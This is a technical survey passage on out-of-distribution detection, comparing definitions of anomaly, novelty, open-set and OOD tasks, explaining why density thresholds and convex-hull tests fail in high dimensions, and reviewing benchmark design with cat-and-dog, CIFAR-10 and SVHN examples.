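Yang and colleagues call the task multi-class novelty detection if a detector only has to accept cats and dogs and reject everything else. If it must also tell the cats from the dogs, they call the task open-set recognition or OOD detection.

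*A Unified Survey* distinguishes the two terms slightly differently. An open-set system learns K of the N classes that appear in the test, and novelty detection is the extreme case in which K is 1. A detector that accepts both cats and dogs then has no obvious name, because it has two known classes but doesn't separate them.

Carreño and colleagues describe a "dynamic" form of novelty detection that does assign each new input to a known class if one fits. Otherwise, the system stores the input in a buffer. When the buffer is full, the system searches it for groups that could be new classes and adds them to its list of known classes. Yang and colleagues define novelty detection as ending once the detector has flagged the input, although they note that flagged samples are often used for later learning.

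### Six images under three definitions

The six test images from the cat-and-dog example show how these choices affect individual cases.

| Test image | Ruff and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | *Out-of-Distribution Detection* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog of a rare breed | anomaly | ID | ID |
| A blurred dog | anomaly | ID for an OOD detector, sensory anomaly for an anomaly detector | anomaly |
| A cartoon cat | anomaly | ID for an OOD detector, sensory anomaly for an anomaly detector | anomaly |
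| A fox | anomaly | OOD | unknown class for open-set recognition |
| An aeroplane | anomaly | OOD | OOD |
| An ordinary cat labelled "dog" | normal | ID | ID, but a case for misclassification detection |

Only the ordinary cat counts as normal under all three definitions. The first column is correct only if the other five images all fall below the density threshold, and whether the rare breed does depends on how rare it is. The breed is ID in the other two columns because its class, "dog", is on the list. Hojjati and colleagues would call it an outlier.

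The fox and the aeroplane get different labels only in the last column. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* limits open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain, while OOD detection also covers data from entirely unfamiliar contexts. If the domain is photographs of animals, only the fox is an open-set case, but if it is photographs in general, both images are.

### Four dichotomies

Yang and colleagues proposed a framework, "generalized OOD detection", to end this confusion. They treat all five tasks as special cases of one problem, in which a detector has some in-distribution and flags whatever falls outside it. Four either-or choices, which they call dichotomies, then separate the tasks:

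- whether the detector looks for covariate or semantic shift;
- whether the normal data contain one class or several;
- whether the system must also classify the normal inputs;
- whether learning is inductive, with separate training and test data, or transductive, with all the data available at once.

| Task | Shift | Normal data | Classify normal inputs? | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | covariate | one group | no | inductive |
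| Semantic anomaly detection, one-class novelty detection | semantic | one class | no | inductive |
| Multi-class novelty detection | semantic | several classes | no | inductive |
| Open-set recognition, OOD detection | semantic | several classes | yes | inductive |
| Outlier detection | either | the majority of the data | no | transductive |

Yang and colleagues illustrate most of the tasks with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In one-class novelty detection, the detector trains on a single digit and must flag the other nine. In multi-class novelty detection, it trains on six digits and must flag the other four. Open-set recognition can use the same split, but the system must also classify the six known digits correctly. In outlier detection, the detector receives the whole of a collection that contains mostly one digit, with a small number of others mixed in.

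The framework shows that two tasks with different names can be the same, as with semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection, which share one definition. It handles contaminated data less well, because none of its four choices specifies whether the training data are clean. The inductive-transductive choice comes closest, but a method can be inductive whether or not its training data are clean. For example, scikit-learn's outlier detector Isolation Forest can learn from a contaminated dataset and then score new observations. This is inductive learning from contaminated data, which is how *A Unified Survey* defines anomaly detection, but the framework has no row for it. It also has no row for the definition used by Carreño and colleagues, in which the training data include labelled anomalies.

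A single source's definitions are not always consistent either. Yang and colleagues first define semantic anomaly detection as having a single normal class, but later divide it into one-class and multi-class versions. They also exempt OOD detectors that model the density of the data from the requirement to classify normal inputs.

### One problem with two benchmark habits

Yang and colleagues conclude that open-set recognition and OOD detection address the same problem, detecting semantic shift, and differ mainly in how researchers test them. Open-set researchers usually divide the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, whereas OOD researchers pair separate datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN.

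*A Unified Survey* also separates open-set recognition from OOD detection by where researchers usually get the unknown classes. It adds that open-set researchers rarely take them from another dataset, although the definition of open-set recognition allows it. For a system trained on the cats and dogs of a larger animal dataset, a fox from the same dataset would thus be a typical open-set test, and a house number from another dataset would be a typical OOD test.

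When the unknown images come from another dataset, they may also differ in resolution, background or style, and a detector can score well by responding to those differences. Taking the known and unknown images from the same dataset largely removes them. A good result on one kind of test therefore says little about how the detector would do on the other, even if the underlying task is the same.

Yang and colleagues mention two further differences. First, open-set researchers tend to avoid extra training data because they want theoretical bounds on open space risk, while OOD researchers often add images of other objects during training, a technique called outlier exposure. Second, OOD detection covers a wider range of problems, including ones where an image has several labels. These are differences in which methods researchers allow and which applications they study, so they don't conflict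 with the claim that the core problem is the same.

According to *A Unified Survey*, outlier exposure closely resembles what other groups call background modelling and semi-supervised anomaly detection, and each group treated the idea as new.

### Which fields have gone quiet

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up that examines which of the five fields are still active. The team includes three of the original framework's four authors. They considered only image research that uses vision-language models, such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with text. They searched the official pages of leading conferences and journals by hand and sorted the relevant papers by task. The updated count covers 2021 to April 2025.

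| Task | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| OOD detection | 26 |
| Sensory anomaly detection | 21 |
| Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection | 3 |
| Open-set recognition | 1 |
| Outlier detection | 1 |

Two of the three papers on semantic anomaly detection also appear under sensory anomaly detection, because their detectors are meant for both. Miyai and colleagues conclude that semantic anomaly detection, novelty detection and outlier detection have become inactive, and that open-set recognition has merged into OOD detection.

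They give a different reason for each. One-class novelty detection has little room to improve on the usual datasets, where performance has reached about 99%. Researchers used outlier detection to clean large unlabelled training sets, but CLIP reduced the need for such sets. Open-set recognition used to differ from OOD detection in splitting a dataset's classes into known and unknown, until OOD researchers began doing the same with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make harder tests. The one remaining open-set paper defines its task exactly as OOD researchers do.

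The merger is well supported within this sample, because the definitions and benchmarks now coincide. The evidence that the other fields are inactive is narrower, because it comes from counting papers that use vision-language models on images. That count cannot show whether statisticians still look for outliers in tables of numbers or engineers still monitor machines for novel faults. Miyai and colleagues themselves note that harder datasets could revive one-class novelty detection. They also change the definition of OOD detection for models like CLIP, which have already learned from a vast range of images.

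Other researchers still describe out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition as two fields. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) call them the two largest sub-fields of research on distribution shift at test time, and analyse their methods and benchmarks together.

### Did a common vocabulary catch on?

The framework has been influential, but its definitions have not become standard. In the 2024 journal version, Yang and colleagues still claimed that the five problems are special cases of one. In 2025, Li and colleagues cited the framework in their 3D review and adopted its notation for inputs and labels, but they matched anomaly detection with covariate shift only, whereas the framework also includes semantic anomalies. A reader who learned the terms from the 3D review would not expect an anomaly detector trained on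 cats to flag a dog, a standard example of a semantic anomaly.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection* also cites Yang and colleagues' survey and describes its unified framework, but it separates open-set recognition from OOD detection by the domain of the new classes, whereas Yang and colleagues treat the two as one problem. In the documentation for PyTorch-OOD, a software library for such detectors, *General Information* calls the framework "a possible nomenclature" and reports that there is no clear consensus on the names. The library's developers chose to treat OOD detection as a yes-or-no decision made in addition to the model's other tasks.

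Carreño and colleagues had earlier proposed standard terms and measured how well their proposal matched existing usage. They assigned one learning problem to each of four words: "rare event" to labelled time series, "anomaly" to labelled data with one scarce class, "novelty" to training without examples of the new class, and "outlier" to unlabelled data. For each word, they collected the 50 most-cited papers since 2000 and the first 50 results after 2014 from each of three search engines. They then compared the word used in each paper with the word their scheme would assign.

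Agreement between the papers' usage and Carreño and colleagues' scheme ranged from 74% for the most-cited papers on Google Scholar to about 50% for the newer papers in the ACM Digital Library. Over all six samples, "outlier" matched the scheme most often, at 78%, and "anomaly" least often, at 49%. Many of the mismatched "anomaly" papers dealt with time series, which the scheme assigns to "rare event". Carreño and colleagues conclude that the literature supports their assignment, but the support is weak for "anomaly", since about half the papers used the word for something else.

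They also believe the confusion is growing. Agreement was lower among the newer papers in two of the three search engines, but slightly higher in the third. The comparison cannot isolate a trend over time, because only the older samples contain the most-cited papers.

### Why usage drifted

Carreño and colleagues attribute the confusion to the number of separate research areas that work on these problems. Two teams gave nearly the same learning problem different names. One predicted landslides from records of past landslides and stable ground, and called the landslides rare events. The other predicted train door failures from records of working and failed doors, and called the failures anomalies. Teams have also used "novelty" for different learning problems. One used it for epileptic seizures after training on recordings with and without seizures, and another used it for foreign objects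 in packaged food after training only on images of normal packages.

Olteanu and colleagues reach a similar explanation from 25 general surveys of outlier and anomaly detection. They used a statistical model to group the surveys by shared word pairs, and found five groups that differ partly in whether they mainly use "outlier", "anomaly" or "novelty". They attribute much of this variation to researchers in statistics, signal processing, data mining and other fields working fairly separately, with different applications and vocabulary.

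The preferred term has also changed over time. In one of the older statistics textbooks that Olteanu and colleagues examined, "outliers" occurs about 3,300 times and "anomaly" 47 times. Aggarwal's more recent textbook uses "outlier" only about four times as often as "anomaly", and in some recent surveys "anomaly" is more common. The surveys still have several basic points in common, including the division of anomalies into point, contextual and collective ones, so they differ more in the names they use than in the kinds of unusual data they describe.

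## What does it mean for a single input to be out of distribution?

A distribution describes how often a source produces each kind of input, but a detector has to judge one input at a time. The same photograph of a cat could come from the source of the training data or from an animal shelter's website, and it may be impossible to tell which from the pixels.

With a thousand images from one new source, a tester could compare their averages and proportions with those of the training data. With one image, the tester has a hypothesis test with a sample of one. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the test as

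$$H_0: x\sim P \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_A: x\sim Q,\quad Q\in\mathcal{Q}$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of ID inputs and $\mathcal{Q}$ is a family of other distributions that might have produced $x$. To reject $H_0$, the detector needs some property of $x$ itself that is evidence against $P$ having produced it. Researchers have proposed different properties: that $P$ could not have produced $x$, that $x$ lies outside the region the training data span, that $x$ has a low density under $P$, or that another source explains $x$ better.

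### Outside the support

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that can estimate their own uncertainty, describes OOD inputs as lying outside the support of the training distribution. The support is, roughly, the set of inputs the distribution can produce. An ordinary die has the support 1 to 6, so a single 7 must have come from somewhere else.

It is rarely this clear whether an image is out of distribution. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, accept that an input outside the support would be an anomaly, and that the photographs of CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN might well have separate supports. But adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images from either source gives every possible image a density above zero under that source, because a Gaussian's tails never reach zero. The aeroplane is then inside the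 support of the cat and dog photographs, even though noise would practically never turn a cat into an aeroplane.

A source can also change how often it produces each kind of input without producing any new kind. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive statistical models, counts sampling as OOD when it covers the whole domain but in distorted proportions. If the rare dog breed became common among the test images, no single photograph of it would be evidence of the change.

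Some researchers describe each possible input by a list of features instead of by its pixels. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls a generated image OOD if no training image has the same combination of the concepts of interest. Suppose the training set contains photographs of cats, photographs of dogs and cartoons of dogs. A cartoon cat is "compositionally" OOD, because "cartoon" and "cat" both occur in the training set but never together. If instead every training image shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, an image with the two animals swapped is "positionally" OOD.

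This definition can classify a single image, but the result depends on which concepts are listed. If the list leaves out drawing style, the cartoon cat counts as an ordinary cat. If it includes breed, pose, lighting and background, almost every new photograph is a new combination. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, asks whether a new combination should count as OOD even if the model handles it well. Excluding such combinations would tie the definition to the model's errors rather than to the input's source.

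### Outside the convex hull

A finite training set doesn't show where the support ends, but a computer can check whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training points. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For images, it contains every blend of the training images. Researchers often call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation.

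In many dimensions, even ordinary inputs fall outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier points if

$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and almost always does if $N$ is larger than that. For 100 dimensions the limit is about 11 trillion points, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the geometric reason, which is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary. A model of such data must therefore extrapolate even when nothing has shifted.

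Real images behave the same way. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that all the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 were outside the convex hull of their training sets. For CIFAR-10, this was still true when the images were represented by the 64 features that a trained network computes just before its final layer. Balestriero and colleagues selected features at random from the 512 of another trained network. With ten features, 92% of the CIFAR test images were inside the hull, and with thirty, none were.

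A detector that flagged everything outside the hull would thus raise a false alarm on practically every ordinary image. It would also accept some very odd images, such as a half-and-half blend of a cat photograph and a dog photograph from the training set, which looks like a double exposure but lies inside the hull by definition.

Yousefzadeh separates moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training data, from extrapolation beyond that scope, and connects only the latter with OOD detection, but draws no exact line between them. The CIFAR-10 test image farthest from the convex hull of the training set was about 3,500 units away, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter. A threshold on this distance could flag images with familiar content, because changing the background behind a cat, or moving the cat within the picture, can also move an image a long way in pixel space.

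### Low density

Ruff and colleagues' definition of an anomaly and the method Bishop proposed in 1994 both use density, which is probability per unit of volume. How likely a source is to produce something in a region depends on both the density there and the region's size, and in many dimensions, regions differ enormously in size.

Take a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, so that each of the 1,000 coordinates independently follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The logarithm of its density is

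$$\log p(x) = -500\log(2\pi)-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the distance of $x$ from the origin. The density is highest at the origin itself. But the squared distance of a sample is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so it is close to 1,000. Samples therefore lie about √1,000, or 31.6, from the origin. There the log-density is lower by 1,000/2 = 500, which means that the density is lower by a factor of about 10²¹⁷.

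Despite this, the chance that a sample lands within 25 units of the origin is less than 1 in 10²⁰. The volume at distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{999}$, which outweighs the falling density until $r$ reaches about 31.6. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use the same fact to warn against confusing a lack of samples with a low density. A detector that flags only low densities would rate the origin as the most familiar point, although the source will almost never produce a sample near it.

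One repair is to flag inputs whose log-density is unusual in either direction. Le Lan and Dinh describe this as a typicality test. For a single input, it accepts $x$ if

$$\lvert \log p(x)+H\rvert\le\epsilon$$

where the entropy $H$ is minus the average log-density of the source and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The origin fails, since its log-density is 500 above the average. A point whose first coordinate is 31.6 and whose other 999 coordinates are zero passes, because the density of this Gaussian depends only on distance from the origin. Yet that first coordinate is 31.6 standard deviations from its average.

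One can generate such points by drawing ordinary samples and rotating each one onto the first axis without changing its length. Their densities have exactly the same distribution as those of the ordinary samples, so a detector that uses only density will flag both equally often. Jaziri and colleagues prove that nearly every single-number score has blind spots of this kind. A different score, such as the largest coordinate, would easily detect the rotated samples, but only someone who suspected such points would think of using it.

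### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a factory makes square tiles whose side $X$, in metres, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The density is 1 for every size, so no tile is more unusual than another. An inspector who records the area $Y=X^2$ gets a different density:

$$p_Y(y)=\frac{p_X(x)}{\lvert dy/dx\rvert}=\frac{1}{2x}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{y}}$$

The density is 5 at an area of 0.01 (a tile with a side of 0.1) and 0.5 at an area of 1, because squaring crowds small values together and spreads large ones apart. A tenth of the tiles have sides between 0.1 and 0.2, and their areas fall between 0.01 and 0.04. Another tenth have sides between 0.9 and 1, and their areas fall between 0.81 and 1.

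If the inspector flags the 5% of tiles with the lowest density, the choice of measurement decides which tiles those are.

| What the inspector records | Density | Tiles in the lowest-density 5% |
|---|---|---|
| side, $x$ | 1 everywhere | no tiles stand out |
| area, $y=x^2$ | $1/(2\sqrt{y})$ | the largest, with sides above 0.95 m |
| tiles per metre, $w=1/x$ | $1/w^2$ | the smallest, with sides below 0.05 m |

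The three measurements contain the same information about each tile. Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector should classify an input the same way whichever coordinates describe it, provided the coordinates can be converted back and forth. Density thresholds and typicality tests both violate this principle. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for practically any ranking of the inputs, there are coordinates in which the densities follow that ranking. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, so the problem remains even when the data are known to follow a standard Gaussian.

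Nobody chooses coordinates in order to fool a detector, but Le Lan and Dinh reply that image data have already passed through transformations that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind, such as the response of the camera's sensor and the resizing of the picture. They illustrate this with a set of coloured pixels. Nearly all are close to black and spread over a sizeable range of dark shades, a few are almost pure white, and even fewer have one particular dark grey. To a viewer, the white pixels are the obvious anomalies. The white pixels occupy such a small range of values, however, that their density equals that of the black ones, and a perfect density model would flag only the grey pixels, which a viewer can barely tell from black. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the two densities are equal only if it is 1/1001.)

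This matters more when a change of coordinates stretches the data strongly. Grubbs's copper wires broke at 568 to 596 pounds. Recording the logarithm of strength instead would change relative densities by at most 5% over that range, so the same wire would stand out. Pixels, compressed files and network features differ from one another far more than that. A developer who measures density in a network's features is therefore making a substantial assumption about which differences between images matter.

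### House numbers that looked familiar

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can assign high density to images from outside that distribution. Many researchers in the 2010s had expected better density models to solve the problem, because they thought a model that had learned the CIFAR-10 distribution would assign low density to anything else.

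A generative model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave higher densities to SVHN house numbers than to unseen CIFAR-10 images. Measured in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density, the house numbers averaged 2.389 and the CIFAR-10 images 3.464, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 dimensions of an image. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five separately trained Glow models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

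Glow computes densities with the rule from the tile example. It converts an image reversibly into a point in another space, then multiplies the point's density under a standard Gaussian by a factor for how much the conversion stretches the surrounding volume. The house numbers had slightly lower Gaussian densities than the photographs, but their volume factors were large enough to make their overall densities higher. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that the volume factor caused this and trained a version in which it is the same for every image, but the house numbers still had higher densities.

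For that version they derived an approximate explanation. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of training images and $q$ the distribution of house numbers, and suppose both have the same average image $x_0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

The second derivative $\nabla^2$ describes how the log-density curves around the average image, and it is negative because the density falls in every direction from there. The covariance matrices $\Sigma$ describe how much the images vary. House numbers vary less than the CIFAR-10 photographs, so their covariance minus that of CIFAR-10 is also negative. The product of these two negative quantities is positive, so the house numbers get the higher density. In their phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As this explanation predicts,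 moving an image's pixels towards middle grey raised its density, and images of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Researchers have disagreed about whether this was a fault in the models, and the answer depends on what one assumes about the support. If the two datasets have disjoint supports, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero, so the high densities must be estimation errors. Le Lan and Dinh attribute this view to a paper written at the same time as theirs. They assume instead that the density is positive everywhere, in which case even a perfect model might give the house numbers higher densities than the photographs. The experiment alone cannot show which assumption is right, because nobody knows the true density of photographs.

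### Better explained by another source

A fair die thrown six times has a 1 in 46,656 chance of landing on six every time, and every other exact sequence is equally likely. Six sixes are suspicious because a loaded die would explain them far better, while 3, 1, 6, 2, 2, 5 has no such rival explanation.

Zhang and Wischik apply this reasoning to the house numbers and conclude that the result of Nalisnick and colleagues is ordinary probability, not a paradox. Suppose the ID source is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD source is a Gaussian with the same mean but standard deviation 0.1. Under the ID density, the log-density of OOD inputs is on average 0.495 higher than that of ID inputs. With 1,000 such coordinates, the difference grows to 495.

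They propose that a detector should use the likelihood ratio, the best score for two known sources by the Neyman–Pearson lemma:

$$LR(x)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

In the one-dimensional example, the ratio is 10 at zero and drops below 1 about 0.22 away from zero. The best detector therefore flags inputs near zero, where the ID density is highest.

The ratio also leads to a probability for the individual input. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs comes from the OOD source, Bayes' rule gives

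$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\,LR(x)}}$$

With a ratio of 10 and an OOD share of 1%, the probability that the input came from the OOD source is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. Even the most suspicious value in the example probably came from the ID source. On this account, whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, and the input itself is only evidence of that.

The likelihood ratio also removes the dependence on coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh note. Suppose a second factory makes square tiles whose sides have the density $2x$, so that large tiles are more common. For a tile with a side of 0.1, the ratio of the second factory's density to the first's is 0.2/1 = 0.2. If we measure tiles by area instead, the densities are 1 and 5, and the ratio is still 0.2. Changing the coordinates divides both densities by the same number, which cancels in the ratio.

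### What the ratio assumes about the other source

A developer needs $p_{\text{out}}$ to compute the ratio, but it is rarely available. Zhang and Wischik show that one can read many published detectors as likelihood ratios that replace $p_{\text{out}}$ with something else. Each replacement amounts to a guess about the unfamiliar inputs.

| Stand-in for $p_{\text{out}}$ | What it assumes about unfamiliar inputs |
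|---|---|
| a constant | they are spread evenly over the whole input space |
| a large collection of other images | they resemble that collection |
| training images altered to destroy the objects but keep the backgrounds | they have ordinary backgrounds and unfamiliar objects |
| a compression program, with probability halving for each extra bit of file size | they are mostly simple images |
| a model that sees only small patches of an image | they share the fine detail of the training images but not the overall arrangement |
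| the training distribution, reweighted towards inputs that leave the classifier undecided | they are inputs on which the classifier hesitates |

Bishop chose the constant, which turns the ratio back into a plain density threshold. This explains why the two inspectors flag different tiles. One flags low density by area, which assumes that foreign tiles are spread evenly by area. The other counts tiles per metre, which assumes that they are spread evenly by length, and the two assumptions conflict. The compression program corrects for the advantage that Nalisnick and colleagues found for flat images, because these images compress to very small files.

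The ratio is the best score only for the $p_{\text{out}}$ that the developer chose. In the one-dimensional example, a detector built for a narrow OOD source around zero flags only values within 0.22 of zero. If the unfamiliar inputs come from a Gaussian centred on 5 instead, it misses nearly all of them, while a crude density threshold would have caught most. Zhang and Wischik do not settle which stand-ins work for many different OOD sources. They suspect that large image collections do well partly because they resemble the images in the usual tests, or even share their subject matter.

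For the cat-and-dog classifier, a developer might use photographs of other animals as the stand-in. The fox then gets a high ratio. The aeroplane is unlikely to have come from either source, so its ratio depends on how the two fitted models behave far from their data. A broader collection from the web would cover the aeroplane, but it would probably contain cartoons too, and the detector might then flag the cartoon cat.

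Zhang and Wischik accept this kind of dependence. They find "semantics" hard to define rigorously and suggest defining the semantics of the ID source as the features missing from the stand-in. But most developers start with a view about whether a cartoon cat is a cat, and would choose the stand-in to match it. The ratio then only applies the view of what is unfamiliar that they already had.

### Four kinds of OOD data

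Most papers avoid the problem by defining OOD data through their source alone. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) expresses the usual condition as

$$p_{\text{train}}(x)\neq p_{\text{ood}}(x)$$

If an input is out of distribution (OOD) whenever the test distribution differs from the training distribution, almost any test set contains only OOD inputs. For example, if 50% of the training photographs and 51% of the test photographs show cats, every ordinary cat and dog in the test set counts as OOD. Yang and colleagues would not count this change, because they usually require new labels. But they count any change in the input distribution for a game-playing system that its designers never meant to transfer to another environment.

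Farquhar and Gal reject "difference in distribution" as a definition because it hides which difference a researcher has studied. Their four replacements each name a kind of difference. Applied to the cat-and-dog classifier, the names suggest the following examples:

| Type | Example | Which of the six test images fit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed distribution | the training photographs after blurring | the blurred dog |
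| Related distribution | drawings of cats and dogs | the cartoon cat |
| Complement distribution | photographs of anything except cats and dogs | the fox and the aeroplane |
| Synthetic distribution | random noise, or pictures from an image generator | none |

The four types cover four of the six images. They correctly leave out the ordinary cat that the model labels "dog", because its source hasn't changed. They also leave out the dog of a rare breed, although it would belong to a related distribution if it came from a breeders' club's collection, where the breed is common.

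The types also overlap. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023), a benchmark that tests detectors on several kinds of shift, separates computer-generated images from corruptions such as blur and snow. Some of its synthetic images come from a generator trained on ImageNet, which made 25 for each class. Their labels are already on the list, so in that respect they resemble data from a related distribution. Fox images from the same generator would be both synthetic and complement.

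A cartoon cat could be drawn by an artist, made by applying a filter to a training photograph, or produced by an image generator. Even if the three pictures looked alike, they would belong to a related, a transformed and a synthetic distribution respectively. Someone who assembles a test set knows how its images were made, but a detector has only the pixels, so the four types are better suited to describing test sets than to classifying single inputs. Farquhar and Gal also supply a template for stating the scope of the shift a paper considers. Instead of reporting success on "OOD data", a paper might report that its detector separates photographs of cats and dogs from photographs of foxes taken in similar surroundings.

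## What do the detectors respond to in experiments?

No definition settles whether a single image is out of distribution, so most researchers use a benchmark as the working definition. They choose two sets of images, call one in-distribution and the other out-of-distribution, and count a detector as good if its scores separate them. A detector can do well on this test by responding to any difference between the two sets, including differences the researchers never noticed.

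### Two ways to build a test

Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, while OOD researchers bring in a second dataset. Wang and colleagues describe the standard small-scale versions of both tests. For the OOD test, researchers train one network on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and test it on six other collections, including house numbers, textures and photographs of places. For the open-set test, researchers train a network on some of a dataset's classes and use the rest as unknowns, so each split needs a new network. One open-set test, CIFAR+10, also uses a second dataset. The network learns four classes of CIFAR-10, and the ten unknown classes come from a related dataset, CIFAR-100.

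In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) object to testing detectors with a different dataset as the OOD data. Low-level image statistics are enough to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from noise, house numbers or scenes, so a detector can pass such a test without recognizing any object. Even datasets of similar objects differ in how their makers collected and selected the images, and newer detectors may only be better at picking up these differences. Ahmed and Courville found that very trivial methods do reasonably well on the usual tests. Some pairs of datasets also share classes, as when Tiny ImageNet, a common OOD set for CIFAR-10, includes CIFAR-10's dogs, cats, frogs and birds.

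They also argue that which differences matter depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognizes objects should still identify the bed. Most systems should tolerate a change of camera or image compression.

For object recognition, Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out one class at a time. One of their tests uses six kinds of spider. A researcher trains a classifier on five, checks whether the detector flags the sixth, and repeats this until each kind has been held out. All the images come from one dataset, and the test covers only new classes, so a detector that passes it might still miss images from a faulty camera.

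The standard pairs have also become too easy for strong models. In 2023, *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* cited an AUROC above 0.995 for a large pretrained network on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The paper adds that there is no agreed measure of "near" and "far". Far sets are not always easier to detect than near ones. In *AOE* (2026), a paper on training with outliers, maximum softmax probability has an average AUROC of 0.880 on near OOD sets and 0.907 on far ones when CIFAR-10 is ID, but 0.803 on near sets and 0.778 on far ones when CIFAR-100 is ID.

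### Confidence and perplexity on text

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) found that the best detector for text can depend on the kind of shift. The paper divides a text's features into semantic features, which are relevant to the label, and background features, which aren't. In a film review labelled positive or negative, "beautifully" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background feature. Moving from film reviews to book reviews changes the background features, but the same labels still apply, so this "background shift" corresponds to covariate shift.

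Let $\phi_s(x)$ be the semantic features of a text $x$ and $\phi_b(x)$ its background features. If the background is independent of both the label and the semantic features, then

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background term is the same for every label $y$, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Even a perfect classifier's confidence therefore stays the same when only the background changes. A density model's score can change, because the probability of the whole text is $p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))$.

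To test this, Arora and colleagues compared two scores on 14 pairs of English datasets, two with semantic shift and twelve with background shift. One score was the maximum softmax probability of a RoBERTa classifier. The other was based on the perplexity of a GPT-2 model further trained on the ID texts. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a text.

| ID texts | OOD texts | Shift | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, perplexity |
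|---|---|---|---|---|
| five news categories | 36 other news categories | semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| four classes of Wikipedia topics | ten other classes | semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| film reviews (SST-2) | film reviews from IMDB | background | 0.662 | 0.979 |
| film reviews (SST-2) | reviews of businesses (Yelp) | background | 0.575 | 0.987 |

Perplexity did better on eleven of the twelve background pairs. The evidence for softmax is weaker because it comes from only two semantic pairs, but it agrees with the theory.

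The softmax detector's low score on business reviews is not obviously a fault. The classifier labelled 94.4% of them correctly, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews it had trained for, so its confidence on the unfamiliar texts was justified. Perplexity detected the change of subject almost perfectly, which is useful only to someone who wants a warning about it. Perplexity can also be misleading, because repeated words make a text more predictable and can raise the probability of a strange text.

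### Tuning on one kind of outlier

For many detectors, researchers use OOD examples to choose the threshold or other settings. If the test uses the same kind of example, the result is weak evidence of how well the detector handles other unfamiliar inputs. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, therefore used three datasets in each experiment: the ID data, one set of outliers for tuning, and a different set of outliers for testing.

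The largest drop came from a network trained directly to separate the ID images from the tuning outliers. It was nearly perfect on new images from those two datasets. But it had learned the difference between those two in particular, so its average accuracy fell to 68% on outliers from a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%.

Shafaei and colleagues ran 308 such experiments for each method. ODIN did best on the larger, more varied images, but its average accuracy on them was below 80%. These accuracies are not comparable with AUROC values, because each was measured at a single threshold set on the tuning outliers. Accuracy also fell sharply for most methods between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same number of images at the same size, but CIFAR-100 covers ten times as many classes, and it is harder to identify what familiar images have in common when they are more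 varied.

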